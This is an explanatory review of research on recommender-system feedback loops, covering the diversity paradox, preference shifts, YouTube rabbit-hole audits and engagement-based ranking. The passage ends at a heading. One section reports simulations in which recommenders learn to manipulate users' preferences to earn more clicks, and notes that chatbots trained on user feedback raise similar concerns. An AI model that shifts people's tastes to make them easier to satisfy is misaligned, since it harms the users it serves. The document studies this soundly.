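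Luo and colleagues also predicted the largest changes among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system's predictions would be least certain for them. The estimates roughly fit this pattern, with relative increases of 1.13% and 1.71% in the two moderate groups and almost no change in the group that already received the most. However, none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The daily analyses also overstate the certainty of the category results because they treat each day of a person's viewing as separate evidence, although someone who watches many gaming videos on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday.

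A change in people's routines could explain much of the same evidence. The campaign may have got some people used to staying up late. The system uses the time of day in scoring videos, so more viewing at 2 a.m. could change the recommendations even if the system had learned nothing new about anyone's tastes. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because they would expect it to repeat old viewing patterns, but a new habit of watching at a different hour could change those patterns. Comparing the two groups' recommendations at the same hour of the night would help settle this.

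The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, reasonable evidence that the feed changed with it, and much weaker evidence that the system discovered a taste for celebrities. For anyone planning a similar campaign, the effect matters more than the explanation, because someone who counted only how many people saw the reminder would have judged it a success. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover what users like, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to watch less.

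### The diversity paradox

The sleep-reminder experiment changed the mix of videos but did not test whether people's viewing became more or less varied overall. Studies that examined variety directly have reached conflicting results. Some support what researchers call the diversity paradox, in which each person consumes a wider range of items while consumption across all people concentrates on fewer. The best-known support comes from Fleder and Hosanagar's 2009 model and Lee and Hosanagar's later randomised experiment across several product categories.

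The two changes are compatible because customers can each buy products that are new to them and still end up buying the same ones as each other. A system that learns from past sales has the most data on popular products, so when it suggests something unfamiliar to a customer, it is likely to choose something that many other people have bought.

By contrast, two 2020 studies of Spotify suggest that recommendations can narrow an individual's listening over time, according to the literature review by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026). In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues used a shelf called "Podcasts to try", which they fixed in the second position on the app's home screen. They compared the number and variety of podcasts that two groups of users streamed, and recorded which part of the app each stream came from.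 The other study, by Anderson and colleagues, examined the variety of what people consume on Spotify.

Variety across a group can increase even when each person listens to a narrower range. Suppose four people all listen to the same three podcasts, one each about crime, sport and history. Personalised recommendations then lead one person to listen only to crime, another to sport, another to history and the last to cookery. Each person goes from three subjects to one, but the group goes from three to four. In the diversity paradox, the reverse happens: individual variety rises while group variety falls. The claim that "recommendations reduce diversity" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which kind of diversity it means.

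Jiang and colleagues describe a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, in which both the films the site recommended and the films people chose became less varied over time. But people may settle into favourites even without a recommender, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the narrowing the recommender caused.

### The adoption rate and the passage of time

Barlacchi and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a simulation based on real purchase and listening histories. After filtering, the data covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and 366 users of the music site Last.fm and 9,254 artists. They tested eight recommenders and retrained each one every month for two simulated years.

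The simulation's main setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a person chooses from the recommendations. At a rate of 0.2, about one in five of a person's choices comes from a list of 20 recommendations. The person makes the rest independently from a different set, in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% come from the person's own history and 20% are unfamiliar. The simulation used adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

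The simulation measures variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item has the same number of plays or purchases and approaches 1 as a few items account for almost all of them. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate one coefficient for each person's choices and another for the whole catalogue, and treat a higher coefficient as less variety.

At the end of the two years, people with higher adoption rates generally had more evenly spread choices, though the difference was large on Last.fm and only slight on Amazon. But sales across Amazon's catalogue became more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody used the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In one set of products, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. The collective effects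 were milder on Last.fm, where one recommender, ItemKNN, increased diversity for both individuals and the group as a whole when everyone followed it.

These results look like the diversity paradox, but when Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed and followed the simulation over time, individual diversity fell at every rate and with every recommender. The following invented coefficients show how both findings can be true.

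| Adoption rate | Individual Gini at the start | Individual Gini after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

After two years, people who use recommendations more make more varied choices than those who use them less (0.40 compared with 0.50), but both groups' choices are less varied than they were at the start. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an earlier paper by the same research team, reported that the loop increased individual diversity. The team now describes that apparent increase as illusory.

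"Illusory" seems too strong. The effect of recommendations should be measured by comparing people who use them with otherwise identical people who do not, at the same point in time. The comparison across adoption rates does this, and it suggests that recommendations made individual choices more varied than they would otherwise have been. The decline over time also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody chose from the recommendations, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. The simulated people tend to repeat themselves even without recommendations, because 40% of the items they consider come from their own past.

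Another problem is that the simulation measures individual diversity with a coefficient calculated only from the items each person has consumed. Someone who plays two artists five times each has a coefficient of 0, the most diverse score. Someone who plays one artist seven times and three others once each has a coefficient of 0.45 and counts as less diverse, despite listening to twice as many artists. As a person's history grows, repeated plays of a few favourites can raise the coefficient even if the person continues to discover new music. The decline may therefore mean that people's choices became less even, without covering a smaller range.

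The concentration on Amazon may also depend on the particular recommenders. The three systems that made Amazon customers most alike recommended little of the catalogue even before the simulated loop began. SpectralCF covered only 1.7% of it, or about 25 items, while BPR covered 7.5% and DCN-V2 covered 4.1%. Each of the other five systems covered at least 39%. Much of the concentration could therefore come from recommendations that were narrow from the start. Accuracy did not require this narrowness, since SGL, the most accurate system on the Amazon data, covered 71% of the catalogue.

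Nearly all such simulations share some limits. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which a different model of how people choose substantially changed the predictions about diversity. *T-RECS* also surveyed 14 simulation studies and found that each used a different set of measures. A simulation can show that a loop can produce the diversity paradox under stated assumptions, but measuring how often this happens requires data from real users.

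### Recommendations in cities

Recommendations of restaurants, shops and other places may produce the same pattern. Barlacchi and colleagues describe simulations by Mauro and colleagues in which, with location recommendations, individuals visit a greater variety of places but visits across the city become more concentrated. Unlike songs, places have limited room, so a restaurant that attracts everyone will have queues. Its neighbours may also lose the customers they need to stay open.

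### Reducing bias in the loop

One remedy is to give more weight to responses to items the system was unlikely to show. In the two-song example with exploration, the leading song gets 95% of showings and the other gets 5%. After 1,000 showings, the songs have about 95 and 5 new clicks. Dividing each count by the song's share of showings gives 95 ÷ 0.95 = 100 and 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100, which correctly suggests that the songs are equally good.

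This correction needs some exploration, because weighting cannot recover responses to a song that nobody heard. It also makes the estimates less stable. Each click on the rarely shown song counts as 20, so a few lucky clicks can make a poor song look excellent. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make simulated users better off and reduce the excess similarity between them. They also recommend that companies record what the system showed as well as how people responded, since researchers need both to separate the two influences.

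Another approach changes the ranking after the system has made its predictions. Abdollahpouri proposes matching the popularity of the recommendations to the user's own history. If 30% of the songs someone plays are niche songs, about 30% of their recommendations would be too. A listener who prefers hits would still get mostly hits, whereas a rule that promoted niche items equally to everyone would ignore differences in taste. In Abdollahpouri's tests, matching recommendations to users' histories benefited both users and suppliers.

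Jiang and colleagues consider a limit on how often a system may show a user any one item. The limit prevents the endless repetition that their theorem depends on, but it requires a steady supply of new items. A system with 1,000 items and a limit of ten showings each would run out after 10,000 showings.

It is hard to know how well these remedies last, because most researchers test them only once, on fixed data. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model. Such tests can miss a correction that works at first and then fails as the system retrains. When Stoecker and colleagues looked for remedies tested over repeated rounds, they found only 24 suitable studies among 347 records, and two of the 24 were not about recommenders. Thirteen of the 24 measured only performance, such as clicks or accuracy,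 four only fairness, and seven both. Ten studies included tests with live users, but seven of those measured only performance, so they could not show whether the remedy had made exposure fairer.

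## Whether recommendations change what people want

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by what a system showed them. Arguments about preference shifts often combine three claims: that recommendations can cause them, that a system can gain by causing them, and that the systems people use today do cause them. These claims need different evidence. For example, a proof that changing users' tastes would raise a system's score does not show that YouTube changes anyone's tastes.

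It is hard to test whether recommendations change what people want, because nobody can observe preferences directly and behaviour can change for other reasons. In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) points out that someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may start clicking on its other videos. They may have wanted such videos all along and only just learned that the channel exists.

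### Why changing users could pay

The best-known argument that recommender systems can get more clicks by changing people's preferences comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that a system optimised for long-term clicks will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more. If a system's recommendations move people towards those tastes, it gets more clicks later.

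In an invented example, a recommender shows one user an item on topic A or topic B at each of 20 steps. The user always has a 0.6 chance of clicking an item on topic A. The chance for topic B starts at 0.5, but each showing makes the user like the topic more and raises the chance by 0.05, up to 0.9.

| Steps | Expected clicks if the system always shows A | Expected clicks if it always shows B |
|---|---|---|
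| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

A system that looks only one step ahead compares 0.6 for A with 0.5 for B, shows A every time and gets 12 clicks on average. A system that plans over all 20 steps shows B every time and averages 16.2. It gets slightly fewer clicks at the start, but the user's growing interest in B more than makes up for them. The calculation doesn't depend on whether B is opera or conspiracy theories.

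The result depends on how easily people change. If each showing of B added only 0.01, B would earn 11.9 over the 20 steps, and the planning system would show A as well. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell lists "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences of such algorithms. Freitas-Groff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change its users, but doubts that current ones do. Freitas-Groff's main objection, which is close to the example above, is that changing people is hard and the gains would probably be tiny compared with those from serving existing tastes.

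### Simulated systems that learn to change users

Researchers have tested whether software finds such strategies by itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the system to offer. In the simulation, users with particular tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to satisfy. A recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, while a short-sighted one scored 5.71.

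Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by users' original tastes. The short-sighted system's score fell to 1.99 and the planning system's to −0.08, so by their original tastes, users would have got nothing from the planner's choices. They also scored the choices by the tastes people would have developed with random recommendations, which gave 2.01 for the short-sighted system and −1.09 for the planner. When they added both measures to the planner's goal, its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell to 5.28. They call this drop slight, but it is about 30% and leaves the planner with less engagement than the short-sighted system, which a company might not accept voluntarily.

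*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a useful test for whether a system exploits its influence on users. The test compares the system with the same system trained in an imagined world where recommendations don't affect preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system exploits what the paper calls "user tampering". In the 20-step example, B would stay at 0.5 in the imagined world and the planner would show A, so showing B counts as tampering.

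In their own simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which few users clicked on but which made them more partisan. An outside observer might have praised the feed at this stage for exposing people to other views. In the second half, the system showed users articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click on.

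A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a safer one did about as well. But the comparison suggests that the gain from tampering can be small.

Both simulations assume that recommendations change people, so they support only the claim that a system could gain by changing them. Some companies use methods that plan ahead. A reply to Freitas-Groff cites Facebook's experiments with such a method for choosing notifications, and Carroll and colleagues mention work at YouTube and Meta. But Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

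### Shifts that nobody planned

A short-sighted system can also change people's tastes, even though it doesn't take the future into account. Suppose the short-sighted system in the 20-step example shows B three times as exploration. This raises the chance of a click on B to 0.65, above A's 0.6, so the system shows B from then on and the user's interest in B rises to 0.9. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted system moved users in the same direction as the planner, though less far.

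Many recommenders are built on methods that, as Dean and colleagues note, treat users' preferences as fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show how this assumption can defeat an attempt to reduce harm. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its recommendations may find them elsewhere:

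probability of harm = probability of rejecting the recommendations × harmful items' share of the appeal of everything available

Chee and colleagues prove that, when users' tastes are fixed, the ranking that gets the most clicks also causes the least harm, so adding a penalty for harm to the system's goal would leave the ranking unchanged. For example, if users reject the recommendations 20% of the time and harmful items have 5% of the total appeal, the probability of harm is 1%. Better recommendations that cut rejections to 10% would cut that probability to 0.5%.

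This no longer holds if recommendations alter tastes. Suppose the most clickable items also draw users towards harmful material, raising its share of the appeal from 5% to 15%. With rejections at 10%, the probability of harm is 1.5%, higher than before the improvement. A company that had added the penalty but assumed fixed tastes could believe it had dealt with the problem.

### Choosing between versions

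Using only short-sighted systems does not reliably remove the incentive either, because companies compare versions and keep the most successful. Suppose one version favours A and another favours B. In a four-step test, the first version gets 2.4 clicks and the second gets 2.3. By step 20, users of the first version click on 60% of items and users of the second on 90%. If people who click more are also more likely to stay, a company that chooses by user retention will keep the second version, which changed its users, even though neither version was designed to do so. Longer tests are usually better because they catch delayed effects, but they also give a gradual preference shift time to improve the results.

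*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the general mechanism with a simple game. In each round, a learner can defect, which raises its reward by 0.5 immediately but lowers it by 1 in the next round. Learners trained to maximise only the current round's reward almost always defected, as their designers intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. In large groups, the learners often began to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for a later gain.

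They also tried this selection on 20 simulated news recommenders, judging them by how accurately they predicted clicks. Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and a system can become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The extra shifts appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems may not be able to exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues selected for accuracy, not retention, and assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic. Their experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it would be on a real platform.

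One proposed fix is to move learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation. X's published formula is short-sighted in the same way as these recommenders, because it only adds up predicted responses to a single post. But a company that tuned the weights in such a formula by comparing user retention could bring back the incentive to influence users. Similar concerns apply to chatbots trained on user feedback.

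### The YouTube rabbit hole

The most thoroughly studied claim about deployed systems is that YouTube leads people down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised it in a 2018 *New York Times* article, suggesting that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful radicalising instruments. A rabbit hole differs from a filter bubble, in which a person can keep receiving agreeable videos that never become more extreme.

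Early audits seemed to support the claim. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues of more than 330,000 videos. People who commented on moderately radical channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones, and YouTube recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones. But Ribeiro and colleagues found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right, and it is not possible to tell from comments whether people moved because of the recommendations or because of their own interests. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that most studies ignored personalisation, and that many started from chosen videos and followed links at random, unlike real viewers.

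Later audits gave automated accounts a viewing history before testing what was recommended to them. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) scored videos from −1 (left) to +1 (right). As accounts followed successive recommendations, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for those trained on very left-wing videos and from +0.77 to +0.79 for those trained on very right-wing videos. This looks much more like a filter bubble than a rabbit hole, because nearly all of the slant was present at the start.

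Studies of real people's browsing suggested that recommendations were not the main route to far-right and extremist videos. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) summarises one that found most viewers of far-right videos arrived from search, the home page or other websites rather than through chains of recommendations. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that viewers of alternative and extremist channels tended to subscribe to them already. Neither finding rules out the influence of recommendations, because YouTube's home page is itself a set of personalised recommendations, and a recommendation may have first introduced subscribers to the channel. YouTube's statement that recommendations drive more than 70% of viewing time is about how people reach videos, so it does not show whether their tastes changed either.

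### Bots that copy real viewers

To separate users' choices from the system's, researchers need to know what would have happened if the same person had just followed the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) approximated this with automated accounts. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, and 93 of the histories contained a lot of far-right content. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random home-page video.

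On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Results were similar for far-left histories and for bots that subscribed to the person's favourite channels, so the finding is less likely to depend on one group or on missing subscriptions.

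A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations respond when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 far-right videos, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos, the home page took longer to adjust, but the sidebar took about as long as before.

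These are good reasons to doubt that YouTube was pushing its viewers towards extremes in early 2023, when the experiments took place. They are much weaker evidence about preference shifts, because bots have no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between what a real person watched and what recommendation-following bots watched as the person's preference. But that person had already been using YouTube. If years of recommendations had turned a moderate viewer into an enthusiast for far-right videos, the method would attribute the enthusiasm entirely to the viewer.

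The histories also came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The study cannot show how the system Tufekci criticised behaved, because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and researchers cannot recreate the earlier version. YouTube said the changes cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%.

### Experiments on people's opinions

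Liu and colleagues tested people instead of bots, in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a site resembling YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that opposed it, while others got three that agreed and one that opposed it. Participants answered questions roughly a week before watching and again immediately afterwards. The viewing took 23 minutes on average.

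The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals, and 12 points lower among conservatives, than in the same groups with balanced recommendations. But on a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost all the effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. These effects did not appear in the other minimum-wage experiment.

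The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and moderates' opinions did respond to whether the opening video was liberal or conservative. A poor measure alone therefore doesn't explain why the recommendations had no effect. But the treatment was weak. Each person made four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 points means that the slanted recommendations changed, on average, only about a quarter to half of one video per person, which was unlikely to transform anyone's politics.

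The fourth experiment is a stronger test of the rabbit-hole hypothesis. Liu and colleagues showed participants fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. This is fairly strong evidence that a single session of escalating videos does not radicalise typical viewers, at least on the minimum wage.

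### What short experiments cannot exclude

Small effects could still accumulate. Suppose each session moves a viewer by 0.002 on the policy scale, a tenth of the smallest effect that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. If the effects add up, 100 sessions would move the viewer by 0.2. If each effect fades before the next session, the total would stay close to zero. Measuring a single session cannot show which of these happens. One way a temporary influence could persist is by changing whom people follow, and there is evidence that X's ranked feed has a lasting effect on this.

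A large effect on a few people is also easy to miss. If 1% of viewers moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but the most susceptible people, whom critics of YouTube worry about most, may share some other trait.

The experiments also leave out other parts of the loop. Liu and colleagues did not personalise the recommendations to participants' past viewing, and creators could not respond by making more extreme videos. Someone could also develop an appetite for angry political commentary without changing their views on policies such as the minimum wage, and these experiments were not designed to detect that.

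### Users who train their feeds

Most of this research infers what people want from what they click on or watch. That becomes less reliable when users do some things to influence later recommendations. For example, parents may play a toddler's songs in a private session so that the songs don't affect what is recommended to them later.

Suppose a viewer would click on 30% of celebrity gossip videos if clicking had no consequences. Knowing that each click brings more gossip, the viewer clicks on only 5%, and the system treats them as having little interest in it. The platform then adds a setting that stops clicks from affecting recommendations, and the viewer's click rate rises to 30%. A researcher who inferred taste from clicks would find a sixfold increase in the taste for gossip, although the viewer's taste never changed. Strategic behaviour can also hide a real preference shift. If the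 viewer's interest grew from 30% to 50% but they still clicked on only 5%, the recorded click rate would not change.

People may also do the opposite and play documentaries they barely watch, hoping for a more educational feed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would have counted such viewing as preference, because their bots would have copied it along with everything else. Researchers could measure the problem by telling a random half of users, truthfully, that their clicks will not affect what they see next. If that half immediately clicked differently from the other, the difference would be evidence of strategy, provided that people believed the message.

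Russell sees potential in people acting deliberately to teach a machine what they want. In the "assistance games" he proposes as a model for AI, the machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, and the two can develop shared conventions that let it recognise when the person may be sending a deliberate signal. A recommender that treats every click as a sign of interest cannot do this. But a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences could still gain by changing those preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, a problem Russell's model leaves open.

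Behaviour can be ambiguous even when nobody is trying to influence the feed. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, Alice and Bob click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. A system that uses only clicks would recommend national politics to both. If Bob then ignores those articles, his record will look as if he has lost interest in politics, though he was never interested in it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the feed on X similarly treats outrage as interest.

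## Engagement as a stand-in for what users value

A ranking system needs some measure of what people want. Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences by treating someone who reads, likes or replies to a post as having wanted to see it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that relies on engagement to a party host watching a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who judges only by how many chips the guest eats will refill the bowl in both cases.

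### The case for engagement

The best argument for using engagement is the amount of data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less. If a million people each see 100 posts a day, the platform gets 100 million daily records of how someone responded to a post. If it also asks one user in a hundred to rate one post, it gets 10,000 ratings. With a million different posts in circulation, at least 99% would have no rating.

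Engagement is also hard to fake when it has to come from many ordinary accounts. Anyone can call their own video excellent, but it is difficult to get 100,000 strangers to watch it to the end. This protection is only partial, because some people sell fake likes, and creators can get real replies by insulting people.

Finally, engagement often reflects what people value. They tend to finish films they enjoy and skip songs they dislike. Even someone with no commercial motive would probably use engagement to rank content. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plug-in that reorders a feed purely for the user's benefit. Without other information, it would have to put first whatever the user engages with most. They therefore model a platform designed only to benefit its users, and examine when engagement would still be a misleading guide to what is good for them.

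### Longer sessions that leave users worse off

The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, while system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. After each item, system 2 would still gain from another with probability q. Once system 2 has had enough, it gains nothing more from that session. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 is not interested.

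Each useful item is worth v on average, and the user gives up an alternative activity worth W to consume each item. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness".

If q is 0.8, system 2 has a one-in-five chance of being finished after each item, so it gets five useful items on average, or 1 / (1 − q). After that, only system 1 keeps the user there, for an average of p / (1 − p) further items. This gives two formulas:

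expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The table applies them to four invented feeds, with W set to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | +1.5 |
| Harder to stop | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | −1.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 items | +3.0 |
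| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 items | +1.0 |

The feed that is harder to stop and the feed that stays interesting for longer both produce nine-item sessions. A platform that measured only session length would rate them equally, although the feed that stays interesting doubles the user's original benefit and the one that is harder to stop leaves the user worse off than not opening the app. The padded feed resembles a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available feed, it must have either higher moreishness or a longer span combined with lower value.

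System 2 also decides whether to visit at all. A user who foresees a net benefit of −1.5 stays away, so the nine items apply only to someone who misjudges what will happen. Suppose the platform raises p gradually from 0.5. Sessions lengthen, and every test looks like a success, until p reaches about 0.71. At that point, sessions average 7.5 items and the user's net benefit is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit. If p is the only thing the platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

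Raising p can benefit users, because the same qualities can make an item both more valuable and harder to stop at. Suppose v is 1.5 when p is 0 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p. With q still at 0.8, the net benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p reaches 0.5, then falls to 1.7 at 0.8. Users are best served when p is 0.5, but raising it further would still make sessions longer.

The model makes the strong assumptions that users correctly predict, on average, how much a visit will benefit them and that past use does not strengthen their craving. If real users are too optimistic about their self-control, they may keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off, so quitting would be a weaker safeguard than it is in the model. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. One could object that someone who watches silly videos after a hard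 day is getting what they want, and that their later regret reflects what they think they ought to enjoy.

### Telling the cases apart

In the model, engagement is a good stand-in for what users value if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If every item is worth 1.5 and moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, a user given the feed with the longest sessions loses at most about 0.17 compared with the best feed. If p can be as high as 0.5, that limit rises to 1.5, which could be most of the benefit of the best feed.

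A platform cannot see p directly, but a small survey could help to estimate it. Users want five items in both feeds, but they consume six in the original and nine in the one that is harder to stop. Asking people how long they meant to stay would reveal the difference. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted time, because it is also zero for a user who never visits.

Surveys can also show whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. The platform could then use its few survey answers to decide how far to trust its much larger store of engagement data.

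### What Twitter's ranking selected in 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter, now X, comparing what its engagement-based ranking selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order, without being told which feed a tweet came from.

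The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. "Out-group" means the opposing political side.

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
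| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave qualitatively similar results for the content of the tweets, so the findings do not depend only on how participants read the tweets.

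These results partly support both sides of the argument about engagement. People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, and the ranked feed made them a little happier as well as angrier. But they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for politics, at least, more time spent did not mean that people preferred what they were shown.

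Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but this might have been because people chose to follow angry accounts. The chronological feed largely controls for this choice. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people do not normally rate twenty tweets in a row. The audit captured each feed only briefly, so it cannot show whether the changes in readers' feelings about the other side lasted.

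### Asking people what they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty collected for each person.

The simulated feed ranked by what readers said they wanted contained less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than the engagement-based feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and animosity came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulated feed also did not clearly improve readers' opinions of the other side. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore give them a politer feed with fewer opposing views.

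This may depend on which groups are involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, engagement-based ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, not just an impulse reflected in engagement data.

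In their simulation, Milli and colleagues could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them. Only three scores were possible, so many tweets tied, and the rule for breaking ties could make a large difference. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase.

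Rating posts one at a time may also miss part of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished content that attracts engagement from content that an ideal news feed would prioritise. They considered the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance. For example, someone might rate every post from an opposing perspective poorly but still object to a feed without any.

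*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested feeds that participants configured around their chosen values, with a language model labelling the values in each post. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with their order in the engagement-based feed. A post's position in the engagement-based feed therefore gave no useful indication of where participants would have put it, although that feed was not systematically the reverse of what they chose.

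### Provocative posts on X

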